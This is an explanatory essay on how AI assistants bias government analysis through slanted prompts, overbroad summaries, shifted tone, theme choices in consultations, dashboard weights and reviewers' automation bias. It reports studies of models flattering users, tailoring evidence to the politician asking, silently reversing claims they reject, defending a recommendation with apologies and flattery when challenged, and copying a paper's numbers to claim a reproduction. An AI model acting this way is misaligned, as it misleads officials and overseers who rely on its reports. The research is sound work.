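Suppose the labour ministry uploads the trainees' records and asks an AI analyst to write the case for extending the training scheme. That is a legitimate request, because ministers have to argue for their policies, and a reader who knows that a document presents one side can allow for it. It becomes a problem when an official copies the document's main figure into a briefing as the ministry's estimate of what the scheme achieves.

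Of the six invented estimates from earlier, the obvious choice for such a document is the gain of £720, which leaves out trainees missing from the tax records. If the finance ministry asks for the case against, its agent could report the loss of £240, which counts those trainees as earning nothing. The two requests would lead to estimates that differ by £960 per trainee, even though both use the same records. Both ministries could truthfully say that an independent reviewer found no serious error in their analysis.

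A one-sided request also makes the answer less informative. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the scheme works. An evenly worded request would return "supported" 80 per cent of the time if the scheme works and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. After hearing "supported", the minister should be

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 92%

confident. Now suppose a request for the case in favour returns "supported" 95 per cent of the time if the scheme works and 90 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The same calculation gives 61 per cent, so the minister has learned almost nothing. (All these rates are invented.) But the minister reads the same word in both cases, and a minister who doesn't know how the official phrased the request will probably become much too confident. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*,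 argue that overly agreeable models pose a distinct risk to how people come to see the world, which fits this example.

Phrasing a prompt as a question may reduce sycophancy. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave three models prompts with matching content, some phrased as questions and others as statements or beliefs, and the questions drew almost no sycophancy. However, these were conversational tests with models as old as GPT-4o, and a neutral question was not enough in Miao and colleagues' experiment, where the belief was in the agents' system prompt. A department that puts its strategy or the minister's priorities into an assistant's standing instructions could similarly bias the answers to every question its staff ask, and most of them would never see those instructions.

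A ministry could instead separate the analysis from the argument. It would first ask how much the scheme changed earnings, specifying the estimand and the rule for a verdict but not mentioning what the minister hopes for. It would then ask for the case for the policy, using only those estimates, though the writer could still choose which of them the minister reads first. For a few dollars more, the ministry could also commission the strongest case against the policy from the raw records. If the two cases use very different numbers, officials know that the choice of analysis matters and can look for the assumption responsible, which in this example is the treatment of the missing trainees.

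## How do AI-written summaries and dashboards change what the evidence seems to say?

Suppose the labour ministry has a sound estimate of what its training scheme achieved. Among the trainees analysts could find in the tax records, yearly earnings rose by £460, with an uncertainty range of £40 to £880. An official asks an AI assistant to summarise this in one sentence for the minister.

"The scheme raised trainees' earnings by £460 a year" leaves out the missing trainees and the margin of uncertainty. "Job training raises earnings" extends a finding about one scheme to job training in general. "The scheme gave trainees a substantial boost" adds a judgement that £460 is a lot of money. All three are plausible, and an official might approve any of them even after comparing it with the analysis.

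### Summaries of research

For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the restriction to the people studied, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. In one trial, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, summarized this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. A health minister deciding whether to pay for dulaglutide would want to know that the result covers 26 weeks and comes from a comparison with a placebo.

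Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The number among the summaries depended on the model, and telling the model not to introduce inaccuracies often raised it:

| Summaries with a broad conclusion, out of 100 | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

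Peters and Chin-Yee can only speculate about why the request backfired. They also compared models with the specialists who summarise clinical articles for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. Press officers have reasons to exaggerate, so they might have done worse than the specialists.

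The measure is strict because it counts changes from "was" to "is", which don't always mislead readers. This makes the figures more useful for comparing writers than for counting misleading summaries.

Newer models have replaced all of these but can still overstate what a study establishes. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six current systems whether anyone had already studied a given research question. The 40 questions came from newly accepted papers, so they were probably new. The answers described a cited paper as a near match 43 times, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong because the paper differed in several core parts, such as the setting or the outcome. When the systems checked the same papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 descriptions.

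The systems could therefore usually identify the overstatement, but still made it in ordinary answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra classified 98 per cent of the questions as unstudied when limited to yes or no, but stated this plainly in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers. A minister who asks whether anyone has tried paying trainees a weekly allowance in rural areas could similarly be told that the idea is largely tested, based on a trial that paid a lump sum in a city.

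Telling the systems to state their judgement first helped only a little. Zyskind had more success with a fixed template that gave the yes-or-no judgement and then the results of checking the closest papers one at a time. This raised Astra's share of plain answers to 95 per cent. An official could copy the method by asking whether each study in a briefing tested the claim beside it.

Some overstatement starts in the source. An assistant that can't open the full article must rely on the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that a language model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section, at least in some fields. The study covers one model and a few journals from a single publisher.

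### Changes in tone

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) examines four models' summaries of 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in about 22 per cent of cases. Among the news interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral, and under 1 per cent reversed completely. A summary of an interview with a worried flood engineer is therefore more likely to make the interview sound neutral than positive.

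These models were small or old, and the study didn't test whether the changes affected readers. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) covered 27 models and found that their news summaries often contained more framing than summaries written by people, with higher rates in science and public health.

Editing can change the meaning too. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The models' revisions changed the meaning more than the students' own revisions did, even when the models were asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages", which turned the student's doubt about whether to have the cars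 into a question of when to have them.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Among those who let a model write much of the text, the share of essays that took no side was nearly 70 per cent higher. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. If the model caused the difference, an official who firmly objects to a policy but drafts with a model could send the minister a balanced list of considerations.

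Models can also alter a claim because it conflicts with what they learned in training. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* with 940 pairs of short documents, identical except for the central claim, which the model would accept in one version and reject in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised about 99 per cent of the versions it would accept, but only 67 per cent of those it would reject. On safety topics it often refused the task, which a user would notice. A version of the open model Tulu 3 reversed the claim without warning when summarising 47 per cent of the safety documents whose claims it was expected to reject.

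### From thousands of responses to a list of themes

It matters if an AI summary of a public consultation silently corrects people's mistakes, because the summary should report what they said. If 200 people object to a phone mast because they believe it causes illness, the minister needs to know that they believe it.

The British government's Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult to analyse consultation responses. Parker reports in *Harder, better, faster, stronger* that the incubator claimed automation could save most of the £80 million spent on this work. In tools of this kind, a language model first reads the responses and proposes themes. The model or an official then merges overlapping themes. Finally, the model assigns each response to one or more themes, which produces the counts in the department's report.

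The choice of themes in a summary can change which objection ranks first. Suppose 1,000 people respond to a plan for a flood wall, and each raises one objection: 280 object to the cost, 190 to noise, 170 to lorry traffic and 150 to dust, while the other 210 have scattered concerns. If each complaint has its own theme, cost leads. If somebody merges noise, traffic and dust into "disruption during construction", that theme leads with 510. Both lists count the responses correctly, but a minister who sees the first may look for savings, while one who sees the second may restrict working hours.

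Other choices affect the counts. If a campaign group sends 300 identical letters, the tool can count them as 300 responses or as one. It also needs a rule for how many people must raise a point before it becomes a theme, and it groups points raised by fewer people under "other".

Parker worries about losing a "golden nugget", a single response that changes how officials think. For example, an engineer might write that similar walls have lasted 20 years, when the appraisal assumes 50. A 20-year life would reduce the wall's benefits below its cost, so this response matters more to the decision than 500 complaints about disruption. But a count of themes gives it a weight of one. Parker concedes that human analysis of consultations is often regimented sorting too, so people could also miss the engineer's response.

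Consult's first live trial, on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, compared the tool's sorting with officials'. Agreement in such a test shows that the tool puts responses under the headings people would choose from the same list. The two could agree even if the list were wrong, because a person using the merged theme would also file a complaint about dust under "disruption". A department could test the headings by having two teams draw up lists independently and checking whether the leading objection is the same.

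*REFER* (2025) proposes prompting the model to reason in frequencies, such as 28 responses in 100, to make summaries of opinions fairer. This could prevent "many respondents" from meaning anything between 50 and 500, though the frequencies would still depend on how the responses are grouped into themes.

### A dashboard that ranks two districts

Suppose an official asks an AI assistant for a dashboard showing which district most needs extra health funding. The official supplies a deprivation score and an ill-health score for each district, both from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning greater need. The assistant has to combine the two scores, and the obvious default is to weight them equally.

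| | Deprivation | Ill health | Equal weights | 60% deprivation, 40% ill health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 64 |
| District B | 55 | 70 | 62.5 | 61 |

B comes first with equal weights, and A comes first if deprivation counts for 60 per cent. If *w* is the weight on deprivation, the two districts tie when

80*w* + 40(1 − *w*) = 55*w* + 70(1 − *w*)

which gives *w* = 30/55, or about 54.5 per cent. This is the switching value for the weight. No data can show whether 50 or 60 per cent is correct, because the choice depends on whether the money should go where people are poorest or where they are already ill.

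Adding another district can also change the order of A and B. Many dashboards score the lowest value as 0 and the highest as 100. Suppose the official adds a third district that is so poor that it doubles the range of deprivation values. The deprivation scores of A and B fall by half, to 40 and 27.5, while their ill-health scores stay the same. With the 60 and 40 weights, A now scores 40 and B scores 44.5, so B overtakes A although nothing has changed in either place.

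Where the red zone starts on a dashboard is another choice. With equal weights and a red zone that starts at 62, B is red and A is amber, although only 2.5 points separate them. If the zone starts at 60, both are red, and if it starts at 65, neither is. An official with 50 districts to review will probably look at the red ones first and may never open the page for A.

With equal weights, A would overtake B if its ill-health score rose from 40 to above 45. The default date range could easily make that much difference. A dashboard that opens on the past 12 months might show 40 for A after an unusually healthy year, even though its three-year average was 48.

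Missing data could have the same effect. Parker points out that people who face barriers to using a public service may be absent from its records. If the poorest residents of A seldom see a doctor, the district will look healthier than it is. Even good records have gaps. When researchers used NHS patient data to study the risks of COVID-19, more than a quarter of family doctors' records had no information on ethnicity. A dashboard that leaves out incomplete records will still display a precise score, and its user won't see that data is missing.

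The assistant could add a slider that lets the official change the weights. This would make the assumption visible, but somebody would still have to choose its default setting. *REFER* notes, in the context of opinion summaries, that users rarely change defaults.

### Summaries written for a particular politician

Advice on prompting often encourages officials to tell an assistant who a briefing is for. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes small tests of how such details change the answer. AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit in Germany and Switzerland that studies how automated systems affect society.

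In one test, a chatbot drafted replies to the offices of two German politicians, both of which had asked which position on AI regulation the evidence most strongly supported. It told the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and the office of Friedrich Merz, a centre-right politician, that the evidence favoured caution about sweeping regulation. It expressed medium confidence in both replies.

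The names may not have caused the reversal, because each email also stated the office's position and the prompt included an instruction to be as helpful as possible to the recipient. The test shows that the whole context can reverse an assessment of evidence, even when the request is for an evidence-based answer. AlgorithmWatch also found that similar changes sometimes made no difference, and it didn't try to measure how common the reversals were.

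Another test changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at a Swiss university, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The chatbot justified the lower score by saying that the foundation was unlikely to hold this view. That is a good reason to check the attribution, but it doesn't justify marking down the argument. Many people would find a case for nuclear power more convincing if it came from an opponent.

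The official guidance that AlgorithmWatch reviewed warns about false information and discrimination, but gives officials little help with answers that are accurate but one-sided. Both replies to the politicians could pass a check for invented sources, the fault that exposed Deloitte's reports. AlgorithmWatch supports proposals for officials to try several wordings of a prompt for the same task.

Outsiders may not be able to examine the prompts. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts under freedom of information law, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

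### Do slanted assistants change their users' minds?

An official who writes with a slanted assistant could adopt its view as well as its wording. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

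*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, reports a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, attitudes moved by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions changed attitudes more than reading ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift.

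A longer experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

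The results are compatible if an assistant's influence depends on how much attention people give the subject. People in the writing experiments had to compose an argument about a disputed issue while the assistant suggested words. People with the covert chatbot encountered its arguments only when they happened to raise the policy, which may have been seldom. An official who uses an assistant for emails and meeting notes is more like the people with the covert chatbot. Drafting a brief on a disputed policy is closer to the writing experiments, and asking for the strongest case for that policy is closer to the open conversation.

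Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is more reassuring about voters than about briefings, because a slanted draft can influence a minister without changing the mind of the official who sends it.

### Political leanings in chat and in analysis

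The researchers in these experiments deliberately slanted the assistants. *Reactive Writers* (2026), another study of opinionated writing assistants, argues that even seemingly neutral models carry systematic political and moral biases, and that any assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to suggest.

A political leaning that appears in conversation may not affect an analysis. A chatbot asked whether the government should spend more on training can choose almost any arguments. If a ministry asks it how much the scheme raised earnings, the data limit the answer. A leaning could then change the estimate only through choices such as how to treat the missing trainees, and only if the model made the choice that suited the leaning. In the immigration experiments, a political belief stated in the prompt shifted the estimates in one study but not in the other. A leaning could more easily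 affect the verdict layer.

Given a plain request, every model that Zahraei and colleagues tested faithfully summarised at least 86.6 per cent of documents on political and other contested questions. They attribute this to the models having no confident belief about the answers. But when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step first, its rate of faithful summaries on these subjects fell to 30.7 per cent, partly because it treated documents as fictional or hypothetical.

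The replies to Esken and Merz don't fit a fixed leaning either, since a chatbot that consistently preferred regulation would have recommended it to both offices. The model's politics may therefore matter less than what the prompt reveals about the minister. A ministry could check for both influences by requesting two summaries of the same £460 estimate, one presenting the training scheme as the government's policy and the other as the opposition's, and comparing the adjectives and caveats.

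## Do people who check AI-made analysis catch its errors?

Lavingia defended the Veterans Affairs contract tool by saying that nobody ended a contract without human review. Most organisations that use AI for analysis would probably say something similar. This defence depends on how well reviewers can spot the AI's errors, an ability psychologists were studying long before language models existed.

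### Automation bias in the cockpit

The research began in aviation. By the 1990s, computers monitored much of an airliner and alerted the crew to problems. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied the mistakes people made when they relied on such aids. In an *error of omission*, the system and the person both miss a problem. For example, no warning light comes on, and the pilot overlooks a dial that shows falling oil pressure. In an *error of commission*, the person acts on something the system got wrong, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning.

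An official assessing the flood wall who copies an outdated discount rate from an assistant's answer makes an error of commission. An official who never asks whether flood damage will grow, because the assistant didn't mention it, makes an error of omission. Hidden assumptions often lead to errors of omission because the page contains no false statement to reject. Most experiments with AI assistants test for errors of commission, probably because it is easier to show people a wrong answer and count how many accept it.

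### Researchers looking for real coding errors

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to policy analysis. The experiment randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team received a published social science article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few of the results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two further tests of the findings. The organisers chose articles they knew contained real errors that nobody had made public, such as incorrectly merged data files.

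Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. Members of the AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the article, data or code themselves. An error counted as major if it could affect the article's claims.

| | Human only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
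| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as teams that could use ChatGPT. The gap is less certain than it looks, because the number of errors found varied widely between teams. The difference in averages is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), though it is clearer after adjusting for factors such as the event and the team's skills (p = 0.006). It is unclear whether ChatGPT made people careless. Among the teams that could use it, those that used it least tended to find fewer errors, although that could be chance.

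The more important result for a government office may be that the average team missed about 85 per cent of the known errors. Judging from the adjusted figures, even teams without AI missed roughly 78 per cent. Yet nearly all of those teams had reproduced the results. To reproduce a result, a team runs the original code and checks that it gives the published numbers. If the code merges two files incorrectly, it will do so again. A department that reruns a consultant's model and gets the same benefit-cost ratio has therefore learned very little about whether the ratio is right.

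The experiment tested how well people with an AI's help find errors in these articles and their code, all written by human researchers, so it doesn't show how well people find errors that an AI made. The teams also had no reward for finding more errors, since every participant became a co-author regardless of performance.

### What newer agents can find

The ChatGPT of 2024 is a poor guide to current systems. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reproduced every tested result for 78 per cent of 54 papers without human help. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 36 per cent.

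That study also shows how an automated check can go wrong. In ten of the tasks, the results could not be reproduced because data or code was missing. Both agents always recognised this when they had only the data and code. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's success rate on these tasks fell to 63 per cent, because it tended to take the expected number from the paper. A department that wants an independent check should therefore withhold the consultant's report until the agent has produced its own figures.

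Someone can reproduce a result without finding what is wrong with it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst caught 30. According to Litvak, the best setup in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found almost the same share, 71.6 per cent. The errors in that study covered more fields and included p-hacking and reversed causes and effects.

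Human reviewers often miss major errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors, or 29 per cent, and short training helped only modestly. Current AI systems seem better than a typical reviewer at finding planted errors, though the comparison is rough because the AI systems were tested on different papers and errors.

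AI models can also find problems that nobody planted. *ReproRepo* (2026) tested this using problems that people had reported when trying to reproduce machine-learning papers. Codex with GPT-5.5 read the papers and code without running anything, and found at least one problem related to those reported for about 90 per cent of the papers from a 2026 conference. The test is lenient because one such problem was enough, while the full collection has between six and seven reported problems per paper.

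How many errors an AI checker catches depends heavily on the model. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they detected. Litvak found that running the same model three times caught no additional errors, while combining all the systems raised the total to 93. An office that wants a second opinion should get it from a different model.

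All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. Litvak had deleted from one paper the disclosures about planning the study in advance and the statement that its authors had reported every measure and exclusion. No system flagged that some measures or exclusions might be unreported. Hidden assumptions are often omissions too, as with the trainees missing from the tax records.

False alarms are another problem. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't measure how many were wrong. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes how the organisers of a reproduction project declared a paper's result incorrect, then withdrew the claim because their check had compared running times in different units. An official who receives 51 AI comments on a consultant's report still has to judge which ones matter.

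### Checking emissions figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a much more routine kind of checking. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure "according to the AI", and the worker had to decide whether that figure was correct. The researchers wrote the "AI" figures themselves to control the errors.

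Each person checked ten tables. The researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure. Average accuracy was 66 to 68 per cent, depending on the version of the task. Someone who rejected every figure without looking would have scored 57 per cent.

The workers caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82 per cent of mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that broke a rule about what counted as a valid figure, such as the rule that it must cover the whole company, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

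A checker can find a swapped digit by comparing two numbers, but has to ask what a figure was supposed to measure to notice that it covers only part of a company. If people miss most errors of this second kind when the figure's definition is in front of them, they are unlikely to do better with a briefing that leaves the definition out.

The experiment can't show how much of this was automation bias, because Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions. Some tables may just have been difficult. One required knowledge of two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 per cent of workers accepted the suggested figure, although it was correct. People who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate overall, mainly because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures.

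### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested 1,372 people on short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

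In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. This widely repeated figure is easy to misread because it excludes the puzzles on which people didn't consult the chatbot, which were about half. Across all the puzzles where the chatbot's answer was wrong, people followed it roughly 42 per cent of the time. Many would have got those puzzles wrong anyway. People without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent, compared with 31.5 per cent for people whose chatbot was wrong and 71.0 per cent for people whose chatbot was right.

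Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly as people received more wrong answers. An official may therefore feel surer of a figure after discussing it with an assistant without having much more reason to be.

A good reviewer sometimes has to say "I don't know where this number comes from". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how AI affects people's readiness to admit they don't know. The 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose a model that almost always got these questions wrong.

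In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it. The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. In that case, 35 per cent declined without AI and 1 per cent with it. With no money at stake, people with AI answered correctly 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

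People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right in total, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. A departmental economist who half remembers that the British discount rate has changed could similarly decide not to object when the assistant confidently gives the old rate.

### When a checker challenges the model

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when professionals tried to catch an AI assistant's errors by questioning it. They logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment, according to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

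When the consultants asked for justification or pointed out problems, GPT-4's replies usually defended the original recommendation. Early replies added statistics and other supporting information. If a consultant persisted, later replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, and then a wider mix of arguments. This is compatible with the evidence that models tend to agree with their users, because a reply could praise a consultant's assessment and still recommend the same brand.

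A consultant who asks three questions and gets three detailed replies may feel that the recommendation has been tested, even though the replies added no new evidence. Walsh doesn't report how many consultants changed their minds because of the replies, and newer models may respond differently. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and using a separate model to criticise the output. For the flood wall, a consultant could look up the Treasury's current discount rate in a minute, and that check wouldn't depend on how well the assistant argues.

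### Pay, feedback and effort

Several of these experiments also tested whether a change in conditions would make people more careful.

| Change | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers | Emissions figures | No meaningful effect |
| Having to supply the right figure after rejecting one | Emissions figures | Fewer corrections; accuracy 68% instead of 66% |
| Limit of 30 seconds per puzzle | Puzzles | Wrong advice followed 72% of the time instead of 75% |
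| Pay for each right answer, with immediate feedback | Puzzles | Wrong advice rejected 42% of the time instead of 20% |
| Pay for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones | Film questions | Right answers with AI rose from 7–11% to 14–17% |

Beck and colleagues offered 75 pence to the top tenth of workers, so most people had little chance of winning it, and the offer had no meaningful effect. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people rejected wrong advice more than twice as often when they were paid 20 cents for every correct answer, with a chance to win $20, and told after each puzzle whether they were right. Because the pay and the feedback came together, it's unclear which one helped. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people without giving feedback and saw a smaller improvement, which suggests that pay alone has some effect.

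The kind of task probably matters as much as the reward. Most people can solve a puzzle about a bat and a ball if they try harder. People working without the chatbot solved 64 per cent of the puzzles when they got pay and feedback, up from 42 per cent when they didn't. Trying harder helps less when a worker doesn't understand how companies account for electricity. Paying an official to check a discount rate won't help if the official doesn't know there is a rule for it.

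Feedback is also much harder to provide in government. If an appraisal assumes a wall will last 50 years, nobody can soon tell the reviewer whether that was right. A department could instead slip reports with known errors into the normal workload and tell reviewers afterwards what they missed, but this would train them only on the kinds of error somebody thought to include. It could also make reviewers answerable for their work. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research by Skitka and others in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their reliance on automated aids.

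In Beck and colleagues' study, workers who had to type in the right value after rejecting a figure let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy did not fall. The extra work mostly made people less willing to object. Whether that is harmful depends on whether accepting a wrong figure does more damage than rejecting a correct one. In the Veterans Affairs review, employees who wanted to save a contract had to do the extra work.

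The time limit in Shaw and Nave's second experiment made people worse at the puzzles generally, but it did not make them significantly more likely to follow wrong advice. Among people who used the chatbot regularly, accuracy on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong fell from 20 to 12 per cent. A deadline would probably also make someone reviewing hundreds of contracts miss more errors, even if they trusted the tool no more than before.

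### When deferring makes sense

Following advice from a system that is usually right can be perfectly rational. Shaw and Nave accept this, and their own results support it more strongly than the headline figure suggests. If the chatbot is right on a share *p* of the puzzles, and people treat its advice as they did in the first experiment, their average score is

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

This equals the unaided score of 45.8 when *p* is about 0.36, so people would have gained from the chatbot if it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. In the experiment it was right about half the time, and on average people with access to it did better than those without.

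This argument is good for someone who just wants an answer, but weaker for someone whose job is to check one. Suppose a department receives 100 AI-built analyses, ten of them with serious errors, and its reviewers accept 80 per cent of the faulty ones. The review stops two faulty analyses and lets eight through. It may still be worth doing, but a minister who hears that an experienced official reviewed every analysis will probably expect the review to have stopped more than two of the ten.

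In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong much more often than a good office assistant would be. It was wrong on about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles, on four of the seven tables that counted in Beck and colleagues' task, and on nearly all of the film questions. It isn't clear how this affects the results. People who see frequent errors have more reason to be careful, so office workers with a reliable assistant might accept an even larger share of its rare mistakes. But in Beck and colleagues' short task, workers who saw three correct figures at the start were no less accurate afterwards than workers who saw three wrong ones. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the effect they found is as strong when the advice is usually right.

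The participants also had little in common with policy analysts. Many were online workers paid a few dollars or less, with no colleagues to ask and no reputation to protect. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw described the puzzles as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" and not a full picture of how people use AI. The researchers in Brodeur and colleagues' study were much more like the people who review government analysis, and they missed most of the errors too.

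### Spotting an assumption that isn't an error

The questions in all of these experiments had correct answers, such as the ball's price of 5 cents, the turtle's colour or the emissions in a company's report. The choice between discounting at 3.5 and at 7 per cent has no such answer. None of these studies tested whether people notice a questionable assumption in an analysis that contains no mistakes. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which machine-learning researchers examine a paper written by an AI agent, but they too are looking for planted errors, of which there are 36.

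The closest evidence comes from Beck and colleagues, whose workers caught 31 per cent of the figures that broke a rule. That rate is probably optimistic for people checking policy analysis, since the workers had the rule on the screen and knew that some figures would be wrong. A reviewer of the flood wall model, by contrast, has to realise that somebody chose the discount rate before asking whether the choice was reasonable. AI reviewers may have a similar weakness. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that agents reviewing 72 student projects reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. The statisticians who reviewed the belief-driven immigration analyses passed most of them, although they could not see the results the agents had left out.

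In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, teams had to look for errors and also propose further tests of each article's findings. Every human-only and AI-assisted team proposed at least one test that the organisers judged clear, feasible, new and relevant to the credibility of the method. This is somewhat encouraging, because it shows that researchers who missed most of the coding errors could still question an analysis when asked to. However, the organisers did not judge whether the tests targeted the choice that mattered most, so the result doesn't show that the teams would have found a decisive assumption.

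The instruction given to a reviewer seems to matter. An official asked to check the flood wall model will probably compare its inputs with their sources and approve it if they match. An official asked to name two inputs that could reverse the recommendation, and to try other values for them, would have to find the cell with the discount rate and change it. None of these experiments compared the two instructions.

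## Do officials defer to AI advice, or follow it when it suits them?

Most people in the experiments on checking had no stake in the answer, such as whether a ball costs 5 cents or 10. But officials often already have a view on a question, sometimes one they have defended in public, and may treat AI advice differently depending on whether it supports that view.

*Selective adherence* means following automated advice when it matches what one already believes and discounting it otherwise. Automation bias, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether the system's answer is welcome. Suppose two officials both believe that the training scheme works, and over a year an AI assistant gives each of them 100 wrong answers about it. Half are too favourable to the scheme and half are too harsh. (The numbers are invented.)

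| | Too favourable, accepted | Too harsh, accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official with automation bias | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60 |
| Official with selective adherence | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60 |

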